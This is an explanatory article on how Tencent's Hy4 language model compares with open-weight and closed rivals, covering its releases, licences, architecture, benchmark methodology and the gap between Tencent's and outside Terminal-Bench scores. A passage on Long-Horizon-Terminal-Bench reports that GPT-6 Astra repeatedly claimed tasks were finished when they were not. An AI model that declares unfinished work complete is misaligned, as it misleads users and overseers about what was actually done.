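# How Tencent's Hy4 scores against open-weight and closed AI models

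## What Hy4 is and what Tencent claimed for it

Hy4 is a large language model launched on 4 November 2026 by Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging service WeChat. The model answers questions, writes software and interprets images. It can also act as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or files. Hy4 is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set in training, and run it without going through Tencent. Tencent calls this "open-source". Closed models, such as those of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, are available only through their makers' services.

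Tencent announced Hy4 as one of the leading open-source models in the world. The evidence consists of public tests that Tencent ran, ratings by engineers and finance professionals, internal tests, and rankings by outside evaluators. How well each result supports Tencent's claim depends largely on which rival models Hy4 was compared with and who ran the test.

### Releases and licences

The Tencent Hy team develops the Hy series, formerly called Hunyuan. Tencent had put Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of developing its AI platform before the first version of Hy4 appeared, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026). The company released Hy3 on 6 July 2026 and an early version of the next model, Hy4 preview, on 28 August. Caixin's *Tencent Unveils Larger AI Model in Bid to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026) presents the short interval as a change for a company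 with a reputation for trailing some other Chinese developers.

In August Tencent described its method as "preview-first", meaning that it publishes an early version, gathers reports from users and then issues the official release. Hy4 preview accepted only text. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the model card that accompanies the download, lists two known faults. The model tends to reason longer than necessary on complex tasks and to check its own work too often.

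The final Hy4 followed on the afternoon of 4 November, Chinese time. It added image input and computer use, the ability to operate programs through their windows and menus as well as through typed commands. Tencent promised the weights "in the coming days", but for the first two weeks people could use Hy4 only in Tencent's own products or through outside services such as OpenRouter. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) dates the release of the weights to Friday 20 November. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026) gives 18 November for the weights of Hy4 Base, the pretrained model before it is trained to be an assistant and agent. The weights of Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model, also came out on 18 November.

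Tencent released the preview under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification. TechNode reports the same licence for the final flagship model, while Local Model Watch lists Hy4 Base under "tencent-hy-license", Tencent's own terms. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) gives those terms for Hy4 flash as well. The two reports on Hy4 concern different downloads, so both may be right. Tencent would then have released the finished model under Apache 2.0 and the pretrained one under its own terms.

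The licence affects testing as well as use. Local Model Watch takes its own measurements of the models it covers, but it left some out for Hy4 because of the licence. Tencent's licence for its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). That licence is separate from the Hy licence, but it is a reason to read the terms of each download before assuming that "open-source" means everyone may use the model.

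### What the size figures mean

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 6 July | 295 billion | 21 billion | 256,000 |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion | about 1 million |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 770 billion, plus 1.23 billion for vision | 49 billion for text | 1,048,576 |
| Hy4 flash | 16 November | about 224 billion | about 12 billion | about 1 million |

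The model's total parameter count, 770 billion, determines how much storage and memory it needs. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, put the preview's download at 1.56 terabytes, about two bytes per parameter. Tencent's instructions for a compressed version run it across eight graphics processors. Outside testers without such a server have to use a copy that someone else hosts.

The model uses only 49 billion of those parameters, about 6 percent, to process each token (a word or a piece of one), because it has a mixture-of-experts design. The preview, whose language part is the same size as the final model's, has 78 layers. In 77 of them, Tencent replaced a single large block of parameters with 257 smaller blocks, called "experts". One expert processes every token, and a routing step picks eight of the other 256 for each token. The model can therefore store as much as a very large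 network, with an amount of computation closer to that of a much smaller one.

Hy4's context, the most text it can take into account at once, is about 1 million tokens, four times that of Hy3. This includes the instructions, any documents and the model's own earlier steps. Agents use it up quickly because every file they open and every command they run adds to the text. The vision part converts images into a form that the language part can process. Tencent counts this part's 1.23 billion parameters separately from the 770 billion.

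### The wording of the claim

Tencent (2026) opens its announcement by placing Hy4 "among the world's leading open-source AI models". In August, the company had put the preview in the "top tier of open-source models".

The claim compares Hy4 only with other open-weight models, so it would remain true even if every leading model from OpenAI and Anthropic were better. "Among" doesn't commit Tencent to a specific rank, so several open-weight models could also be better than Hy4 without making the claim false. Tencent's sentence doesn't name a test or type of work by which to judge Hy4, but the claim would be hard to defend if a whole group of open-weight models were clearly ahead on most kinds of task.

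Tencent also makes narrower claims that are easier to check. It says Hy4 was the best "open-source model" in a comparison on financial tasks and came first in nine of twelve office scenarios "within the mainland Chinese market". Neither claim places Hy4 above the American closed models, but comparisons with those models are still useful because they show how far open-weight models as a group trail the leading models.

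### The rivals

The financial comparison that Tencent published at launch includes three Chinese models, one of which is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek (2026) announced it on 10 September, and its weights are available under the permissive MIT licence. Tencent used the 17 October version, whose release TechNode covers in *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). It is a large model, with 552 billion parameters, but it uses only 8 billion of them per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. DeepSeek introduced it as the smallest member of a new family and said that it outperformed the company's previous flagship, V4 Pro. For each token it writes, V4.1 Flash uses about a third as many parameters as Hy4, Tencent's largest model.

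Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, was available by the time Hy4 launched. In August, Tencent had compared the preview with its predecessor, Kimi K3, and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Dotson (2026), in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*, counts Moonshot and Z.ai among the makers of current open-weight frontier models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max is another Chinese rival, but Tencent did not include it in the financial comparison.

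In the week Hy4 launched, the current closed models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Stronger ones arrived within days. Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and by 17 November the research group Epoch AI had tested it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A comparison from launch day therefore understates the current gap between Hy4 and the best closed models.

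### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 70 percent usually means the model passed 70 of every 100 tasks, but the score also depends on several decisions by whoever ran the test.

One of them is the harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and time limits during a test. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, for example, the harness determines which commands the model can use, what happens when the accumulated text outgrows the context window, and when to stop. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Tencent develops Hy4 together with its own agent products, WorkBuddy for office work and CodeBuddy for programming, so a test inside either of them gives Hy4 an advantage over models that were not tuned for it.

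Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. Hy4 preview has two levels, "high" (the default) and "no_think". More reasoning tends to raise scores on hard tasks but takes more time. If one model runs at its highest level and another at a middling one, part of any gap between their scores comes from the setting.

The number of attempts can matter even more. A language model's output is partly random, so it may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Some testers count a single attempt, some average over several, and some award the point if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 50 percent, allowing four attempts raises the same model's chance of passing to about 94 percent.

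Small gaps between scores can also be due to chance. On a test of n tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of the score is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the fraction of tasks solved. For 200 tasks and a score near 50 percent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better.

The last part of an evaluation is the grader. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run a set of checks on a piece of code. Slide decks and investment memos can't be graded that way, so people or another language model must judge them. In a blind evaluation, human raters aren't told which model produced which output, so a familiar brand name can't sway them. The organiser still chooses the tasks, rival models and raters, and for the blind evaluation of the preview, Tencent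 drew all 163 raters from its own staff.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is an example. In the figures that Local Model Watch reproduces from Tencent, the pretrained versions of Hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tie at 97.3 percent. DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro, scores slightly lower, but this doesn't mean it is the weaker model.

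Some evaluators combine many benchmark scores into a composite index, which is a single weighted average. The weights can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 80 in mathematics and 50 in coding, and another scores 60 and 66. With equal weights, the first model leads by 65 to 63. If coding counts for three quarters, the first model trails by 57.5 to 64.5.

A company that tests its own model makes all these choices itself and decides which results to publish. It knows which settings suit its model and has less reason to look for the best ones for a rival. None of this requires dishonesty. In a recent case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's launch figures put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were then leading closed models. The early outside evidence in Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, pointed to good value for money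 but not to a clear lead in ability.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes, and a poorly chosen setting can unfairly lower a new model's score. But they usually apply the same procedure to every model and have no competing product. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that analysed Tencent's results for the preview, advised reading them as a snapshot from tests that Tencent had selected. Some figures for the final Hy4 are even harder to interpret. For example, Tencent reported percentage gains over the preview on two game-development tests but, as Dotson pointed out, did not release the preview's scores on them.

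## The August preview's scores on coding, tool use and reasoning

Tencent's August scores for Hy4 preview are the baseline for judging how much the final model improved. Tencent put most of them in a chart on the model card. The South Korean outlet The Elec and the South China Morning Post reported many of the figures, and IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026) collects them. Scores below are out of 100, and a dash marks a figure missing from those accounts.

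| Test | Hy3 | Hy4 preview | Rivals in Tencent's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | – | 65.7 | Kimi K3 63.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | – | 82.9 | Claude Opus 5 89.5 and 85.8 (two configurations), GLM-5.3 81.3, Kimi K3 80.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro 77.3 |
| DeepSWE | 28.0 | 64.3 | Kimi K3 67.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro 62.7, Qwen3.8 Max 56.6 |
| SWE Atlas Refactoring | 32.9 | 53.3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 85.4 | Kimi K3 88.3 |
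| MCP-Atlas | – | 83.7 | – |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 56.2 | 74.1 | – |
| APEX-Agents | 24.4 | 37.1 | – |
| OneMillionBench, with tools | 51.6 | 65.4 | – |
| SkillsBench 1.1 | – | 62.9 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 92.3 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 43.4 without tools, 55.4 with them | – |

The figures for MCP-Atlas and Humanity's Last Exam are reported scores with weaker documentation than the rest.

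Tencent called the improvement over Hy3 the largest it had measured between two generations. The DeepSWE score more than doubled, and scores rose by about 13 to 20 points on the other five tests with a figure for Hy3. Because both models are Tencent's own, the comparison can't be skewed by a badly set up competitor, but Tencent could still have given the newer model a better harness or more time.

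### Fixing software

The SWE-bench benchmarks give a model the code of a real project and a description of a fault or a missing feature. The model edits the code, and a program then runs the project's tests. The model gets credit only if the requested change works and doesn't break anything that worked before. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, requires longer changes that often affect several files. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, whereas the original SWE-bench used only Python.

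On SWE-bench Pro, the preview scored 2.4 points higher than Kimi K3 and reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The public part of the test has 731 tasks, so a score near 65 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The lead over Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance.

The same goes for two of the preview's leads on SWE-bench Multilingual. It led GLM-5.3 by 1.6 points and Kimi K3 by 2.1, but its own score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Its 5.6-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is stronger evidence. Claude Opus 5 beat the preview by 2.9 points in one configuration and 6.6 in the other.

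DeepSWE, from Datacurve, is another test of software engineering. Kimi K3 scored 3.2 points higher than the preview, which scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The preview beat Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max by 7.7 points, although Qwen3.8 Max has about three times as many parameters. Qwen3.8 Max is the version that Alibaba hosts, and the downloadable model behind it, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, may not score exactly the same.

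The refactoring test from SWE Atlas tests whether a model can reorganise code without changing what the code does. The preview scored 53.3, a large improvement on Hy3, but without rivals' scores we can't tell where it stood among open-weight models.

Overall, the preview scored close to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on software work, and somewhat ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That fits Tencent's claim that it belongs in the top tier of open-source models, provided Tencent tested the rival models fairly.

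### Using tools

MCP-Atlas, also from Scale AI, tests whether a model can find and combine the right tools. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside software such as a database or a search service. The request doesn't name the tools to use, so the model has to choose from those available, call several in a sensible order and build an answer from the results.

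Toolathlon tests agents on longer tasks across everyday applications, such as reading a set of emails, updating a spreadsheet and then sending replies. A program checks the final state of the applications, so an agent gets no credit for claiming work it didn't do. On Toolathlon-Verified, the version Tencent used, the preview scored almost 18 points higher than Hy3.

APEX-Agents and OneMillionBench draw their tasks from professional work, which in APEX-Agents includes investment banking, management consulting and law. The preview scored 37.1 on APEX-Agents, its lowest score in the table, but the tests differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that professional work is its weakest area. SkillsBench measures how well agents use "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of task.

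### Answering expert questions

The preview scored 92.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which means it got roughly 15 wrong. Specialists wrote the questions so that capable people from other fields would usually get them wrong, even with web access. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. The standard error is nearly 2 points, and the test is close to saturated.

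Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement. It has 2,500 questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects, and includes only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. The preview's reported score rose by 12 points with tools, which usually means web search and running code. A score with tools measures research skill as well as knowledge and reasoning, so it isn't comparable with another model's score without them.

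Some of the exam's questions include images, but the preview could read only text. Developers of text-only models often report results for the text questions alone. The final Hy4 accepts images, so comparing the two versions is fair only if both scores cover the same questions.

The headline comparisons left out weaker results from the preview. According to commentary published on Medium and cited by IntuitionLabs, these were on the programming benchmarks SWE-Marathon and ProgramBench and the mathematics benchmarks HorizonMath and BrokenArXiv.

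### Two runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI models work in a command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues introduced it in *Terminal-Bench* as a set of hard, realistic tasks. Epoch AI describes each task as having an instruction, a self-contained computing environment and a script that checks the result.

In one example task from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the model must train a small program to classify Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes and correctly classify at least 62 percent of a hidden set of reviews. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, gives credit for a task only if the work passes every check.

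Version 2.1, released in May, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, according to the project's own site (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine relied on outside software that had changed since the team built the test. Eight had limits on computing resources that were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their checks. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, contributed to 11 of the fixes.

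Tencent reported 85.4 percent for the preview on this version, which corresponds to 76 of the 89 tasks. Vals AI measured 55.06 percent, or 49 tasks. The preview tied for 49th among the 76 entries in the outside ranking, but Tencent's score would have put it fourth, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how the preview and the six rivals did in that ranking.

| Model | Score with the Terminus 2 harness | Average time per task |
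|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.8 | 6 min 13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6 | 12 min 33 s |
| Kimi K3 | 80.9 | 10 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.5 | 13 min 7 s |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.4 | 14 min 51 s |
| Hy4 preview | 55.1 | 18 min 29 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (13 August version) | 54.7 | 14 min 22 s |

The preview was level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and far behind the other five models. It trailed Qwen3.8 Max by 12 points, although it had beaten that model on DeepSWE in Tencent's comparison.

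Kimi K3 also scored lower in the outside run than in Tencent's comparison, but it dropped only 7.4 points, from 88.3 to 80.9, while the preview dropped 30.3. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Tencent's August comparison, scored almost the same in two separate measurements. The archived leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists it at 87.4 percent with OpenAI's own Codex harness, and Vals AI measured 87.3 percent with a different harness. A stricter procedure that lowers every model's score by a similar amount therefore can't explain the preview's result.

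Chance can't explain the gap either. On a single run through 89 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points for a score near 55 percent and about 4 for one near 85. The gap is more than four times the combined standard error. The outside score also probably rests on more than one run, since the scores in that table are multiples of 1/267, as they would be if averaged over three runs of 89 tasks.

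#### Which settings the two testers disclosed

Vals AI used Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness that gives every model the same simple access to a terminal. It limited the time for each task, as the benchmark does, and reported "pass@1", the share of tasks a model solves on its first try. It did not state the reasoning effort.

Tencent's model card doesn't give the harness, time limit or number of attempts for the score of 85.4. If the outside testers left the preview at its default reasoning effort, "high", both runs probably used the same level. Their tasks took more than 18 minutes on average, so they probably didn't turn reasoning off.

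Some developers disclose much more. The reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists Anthropic's settings for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 82 percent on the previous version of the test. Anthropic used Terminus 2 with maximum reasoning effort, made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, allowed 1 million tokens per task and kept the standard time limits. An outside tester could use these details to try to repeat the run.

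#### What might explain the gap

A different harness is one possible cause. In the outside table, GPT-5.5 scores 76.4 percent in Terminus 2 and 57.3 percent in each of two other harnesses, one of them OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 2 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Anthropic's Claude Code. Tencent may have tested the preview in its own CodeBuddy, but that is conjecture.

Counting the better of two attempts could raise a score of 55 percent to at most about 80 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a second attempt rarely helps on tasks the model almost never solves. There is no evidence that Tencent counted attempts this way.

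The best-supported explanation is that the preview ran out of time. Only two other models in the outside table took longer per task, and both scored below 35 percent. GLM-5.2 used almost exactly as many tokens per task as the preview but finished in about three quarters of the time. Tencent had also admitted that the preview reasoned for too long and checked its work too often. Those habits do little harm in a test without a strict time limit, but they can make a correct approach fail when time runs out.

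Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat such limits as a source of error. For version 4.0, they recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for each task, which led to fewer timeouts than in version 3.0. Vals AI has since replaced version 2.1 with 4.0 in its composite index.

It is unclear how much of the gap timeouts could explain, because the published results don't show how many of the preview's 40 failures in the outside run were timeouts. The preview would have had to solve 27 of those tasks, about two thirds, to reach Tencent's score. A model's speed also depends on the servers that run it, so the same weights might have scored higher on a faster service.

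Tencent's 85.4 may be an accurate result under generous conditions. But a customer who runs the preview through an outside service, in a general-purpose harness and with ordinary time limits, should expect a score closer to 55. Until Tencent publishes the settings behind the 85.4, that score is weak evidence that the preview ranks high among open-weight models.

### A test with a three-hour limit

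*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) can help check the explanation based on time, because it uses the same harness but gives each model three hours per task. It tested 15 models on 77 tasks. The preview solved 15 tasks, or 19.5 percent.

The tasks are much larger than those in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 23 of them, the agent has to find and repair faults in a broken analysis, for example of climate data or medical scans. In another 30, it has to rebuild a scientific or engineering program without seeing the original code. The agent sees how the program behaved in six situations, and its version must also give the right results in three hidden ones. The remaining tasks include speeding up a database and surviving as long as possible against a strong chess program.

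Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and counts as solved at 0.95 or above. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 32 and Kimi K3 17. The preview came next, tied with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GLM-5.3 followed with 12. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eighth. The test included no Claude models.

The preview's result on the 77 tasks has a standard error of about three and a half tasks, so its rank relative to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is uncertain. The gap between the preview and the two OpenAI models is far too large to be due to chance.

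The preview did much better against its Chinese rivals here than in the outside run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it was 26 points behind Kimi K3 and 16 behind GLM-5.3. The extra time clearly helped, since the tasks it solved took a median of 121 minutes, and Li and colleagues calculated that a one-hour limit would have dropped it from fourth place to ninth.

The delay came from the length of each step. The preview averaged 141 seconds per step, the slowest of the models tested, while the fastest needed 23. As a result, the preview completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours. It didn't need unusually many steps to solve a task, with a median of 58 compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

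This is good evidence that time limits lower the preview's scores, at least on long tasks. The gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may have a different cause, since the tasks there are different and the two testers may have used different servers.

The preview's slow, careful approach also had an advantage. It claimed success less readily than GPT-6 Astra, which might suit a user who can't check every result. When an agent in this test declares a task finished, the harness checks the work and sends the agent back if the work fails. GPT-6 Astra typically made its first claim after 7 minutes and averaged 24 claims on each task it never solved. The preview was one of four models that often waited 1.5 to 2.5 hours before their first claim and averaged between 3 and 14 claims on each unsolved task.

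The preview was also the cheapest model to run. Li and colleagues estimated from public prices that it cost $3.71 per task, compared with $17.67 for Qwen3.8 Max, $32.09 for Kimi K3 and $397.16 for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3 solved two more tasks than the preview at more than eight times the cost. Part of the saving arose because the preview was slow and so made only about 79 calls per task, fewer than half as many as Kimi K3.

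This result can't serve as outside confirmation, because Tencent staff and their academic partners ran the test. The preview's download page lists it as a community submission, but the paper's first author, who works both in Tencent's Hy group and at the University of Maryland, posted it. Seven of the 17 authors have a Tencent affiliation. However, the paper documents its settings far better than Tencent's model card does, and its ranking is hardly flattering to the company.

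Li and colleagues write that all models ran with "xhigh" reasoning, but the preview doesn't have that level and presumably ran at "high" instead. They also present Terminus 2 as the shared harness but note elsewhere that the two Gemini models ran under a different one. The preview and Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore tied under different conditions.

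## Tencent's launch scores for Hy4 on reasoning, coding and agent tests

Tencent gave public benchmarks much less prominence when it launched the final Hy4 than it had in August. The figures in its launch release come from its own tests, its partners' tests and a blind rating by finance professionals. Tencent says in the release that Hy4 became better at following instructions, understanding long texts and completing long agent tasks, but gives no public benchmark scores to support this.

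Tencent published its benchmark results as a chart in its technical blog, and most press coverage repeated the conclusions without the numbers. The table shows the few figures that indicate how Hy4 compares in reasoning, coding and agent work. A dash means the launch release and the press reports on it give no score.

| Test | Hy4 | Hy4 preview | A rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 31 | – | Claude Fable 5.2: 49.1 |
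| Agents' Last Exam | – | 22.8 | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 92.3 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | – | 65.7 | Kimi K3: 63.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | – | 82.9 | Claude Opus 5: 89.5 |

No row has a score for both versions of the model, so these figures can't show how much Hy4 improved between August and November.

### The claim that Hy4 beat its Chinese rivals

The chart became known mainly through *实测腾讯Hy4* (Zhang, 2026), a review for the Chinese technology site ifanr. Citing Tencent's blog, Zhang writes that Hy4 outscored DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and other Chinese models. Zhang also writes that Hy4 came first among open-weight models on several benchmarks.

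Zhang's text doesn't name the benchmarks or give the margins, so readers can't tell from it how many tests Hy4 won, tied or lost. "Outscored" could mean that Hy4 led on every test, on average, or only on the tests Tencent chose to highlight, and the lead could be half a point or ten points.

First place on several benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds. If four equally good models each have a one-in-four chance of coming first on any test, each will come first three times on average over twelve tests. The chance that a particular model comes first at least twice is 1 − 0.75^12 − 12 × 0.25 × 0.75^11, or about 84 percent. A model that is only as good as its rivals should therefore come first on a few tests, and on more if its maker selects them.

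*实测腾讯Hy4* (2026), a review by ifanr (爱范儿), places Hy4 "among" the strongest open models when summarizing Tencent's blog, as Tencent's own announcement does. The review ends with a stronger claim than Tencent's, saying that Hy4 has taken the title of strongest open-source model.

Outside results also show that Hy4 doesn't beat all three rivals at everything. The evaluator Artificial Analysis gave Hy4 35 points on its composite index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, according to DoNews' *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (2026). The index is a weighted average, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have beaten Hy4 on at least one of its components. But Hy4 was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Agent Arena, which draws on tasks set by real users. It ranked 13th overall and first among Chinese models there, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026).

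First place among open-weight models is little evidence that Hy4 beats rivals Tencent didn't test. Zhang doesn't name a Qwen model, although Tencent included Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max in its August comparison. Zhang also doesn't name a model from Mistral, a French company that Dotson counts among the makers of current open-weight frontier models. The summary gives no scores for closed models, so readers can't use it to tell how far Hy4 is from the best models overall.

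### FrontierCode 2.0

The final Hy4's clearest public coding result is 31 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which DoNews describes as the best score of any Chinese model. The coding company Cognition launched this test on 27 October, eight days before Hy4 came out. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the test grades a model's changes to a software project on whether the project's maintainer would accept them into the shared code.

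This is a stricter standard than SWE-bench's, where a change earns credit if it passes the project's automatic tests. A maintainer might reject code that passes those tests because it is hard to read, repeats work that exists elsewhere in the project or alters things that nobody asked to change.

The benchmark's late launch makes the result more convincing. A model can score well on an old benchmark partly because its training data included the tasks and their solutions. Tencent had little time to train Hy4 on anything published on 27 October, although the training data could include material that was public before then.

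First place among Chinese models would also be a good result for a model that doesn't specialise in programming. Tencent's Hunyuan team said in a Reddit Q&A on 21 November that it had built Hy4 more for general use than rivals that lean towards coding, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

DoNews doesn't say who ran the test, which harness they used or what the other Chinese models scored. Hy4 would be practically level with Kimi K3.1 Pro if Kimi scored 30 percent, but well ahead if it scored 20. The preview scored 30 points lower in an outside run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 than in Tencent's own run, which is a reason to want the missing details before relying on the ranking.

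Hy4's gap with the best closed models is clearer. Five days after Hy4's launch, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in Anthropic's own comparison. That is 18 points above Hy4's score, which would have to rise by more than half to match it. Different test settings could account for some of the gap, but the result gives no evidence that Hy4 had caught up with the leading closed models in programming.

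### Agents' Last Exam

When Reddit users asked about missing benchmarks, the Hunyuan team pointed to Agents' Last Exam as an example of the newer, harder tests it prefers, according to Yicai Global. The test measures whether a model can carry out tasks as an agent, and models still have plenty of room to improve on it. The preview scored 22.8, while GPT-6 Astra is listed at 59.3.

If these scores are percentages of tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra finishes about 59 of every 100 tasks and the preview about 23. A user who handed over three such tasks could expect GPT-6 Astra to complete all three about 21 percent of the time. For the preview, the chance would be about 1 percent. (This assumes that success on one task doesn't affect the next, and that all the tasks are equally hard.)

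If the test gives partial credit, however, the scores are averages and may not reflect how many tasks each model finished. A model could average 22.8 by completing about a fifth of the tasks and failing the rest, or by partly completing nearly all of them, which would be much less useful to someone who needs finished work.

The gap of 36.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the exam had only 50 tasks, each passed or failed in a single attempt, the gap would be about four times the standard error of the difference. The settings are a more serious concern, because the preview was slow and a tight time limit could have cut off some of its work, as probably happened on Terminal-Bench.

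The final Hy4's score on Agents' Last Exam is missing, but the preview's gains over Hy3 on two other agent tests give a sense of what a large improvement would look like. The preview scored 12.7 points higher than Hy3 on APEX-Agents and 17.9 points higher on Toolathlon-Verified. An equally large gain on Agents' Last Exam would put the final Hy4 between about 35 and 41, still around 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

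Even that may be optimistic, because the preview had more than two and a half times as many parameters as Hy3, whereas the final Hy4's language part is the same size as the preview's. But Tencent trained the final version for longer, and agent skills depend heavily on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The team told Reddit users that Hy4 still had considerable room for improvement in post-training.

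### Long tasks in a reviewer's hands

ifanr had access to Hy4 before the launch and tried it on several long agent tasks in WorkBuddy. In one, Zhang asked for a realistic 3D game about shooting bottles in a backyard at dusk. The instructions covered the lighting, the way glass should bend and reflect light, slow-motion effects, sound and scoring. The model had to research, build, review and repair the game by itself.

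The first version worked and had breaking glass, sound effects and a score, but it didn't feel much like a game. Zhang then gave Hy4 a reference video and asked for more exciting shooting, and Hy4 revised the game accordingly.

A second task was to rebuild Flighty, a real-time flight-tracking app, using a reverse-engineering tool. Hy4 reproduced the features, including the paid ones, but its interface looked obviously AI-made. The design was much better after another round of instructions. Some errors remained, partly because the flight data and maps depended on outside services.

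Hy4 also turned a folder of research papers into 14 slide presentations, a spreadsheet and a 19-page report in half an hour, according to 爱范儿. The reviewer found the spreadsheet unexpectedly complete, because Hy4 had extracted and sorted details from the papers instead of just listing their titles and authors.

These trials are evidence that Hy4 can keep a large task going and deliver usable files, but they are much weaker evidence of how it ranks against other models. WorkBuddy gives Hy4 an advantage, and the review doesn't report rivals' results on the same tasks. The reviewer also stepped in when the first attempt disappointed, which a benchmark normally doesn't allow. A model that needs two or three rounds of correction can be very useful to a patient person but still score badly on a test that counts only the first attempt.

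Working with mathematicians at Peking University, Hy4 found a counterexample to the Méndez–Pinto–Villarreal conjecture, a proposed statement in algebra, 爱范儿 reports. This reasoning result depends less on a reviewer's taste, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture. It also went through formal verification, in which a computer program checks every logical step.

This is stronger evidence of ability than a high mark on exam questions, since no answer existed for the model to memorise. But it is a single success, whereas benchmark results would also include the problems the model failed to solve and show how DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models did on the same problems.

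### Why GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench are missing

Users at the Reddit session noticed that Tencent had not published Hy4's results on common benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. The team, which included Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, answered that these tests were old and had become saturated. The team also said it improves its models through better training data and varied internal evaluations and does not deliberately pursue leaderboards, according to Yicai Global.

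Yao had already said repeatedly before the August release that Tencent's team cared more about whether a model works well in real use than about training it to excel at tests. Tang Daosheng, a senior executive vice president, made a similar point about the industry, saying that people first looked at parameter counts and test scores but now care more about what a model does for them in a particular situation, DoNews reports.

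#### Are the tests really saturated?

The argument is sound for GPQA Diamond. The preview had missed only about 15 questions, so Hy4 would have had to miss no more than about six for the improvement to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A real but modest improvement in scientific reasoning would be almost impossible to detect on this test.

SWE-bench Multilingual is getting close to its limit, since the best score in Tencent's August comparison was almost 90 percent. SWE-bench Pro isn't saturated for Hy4. The preview scored 65.7 percent, leaving about 250 of the 731 public tasks unsolved, so there was still room for a gain of about 5 points, which would have been enough to stand out from chance.

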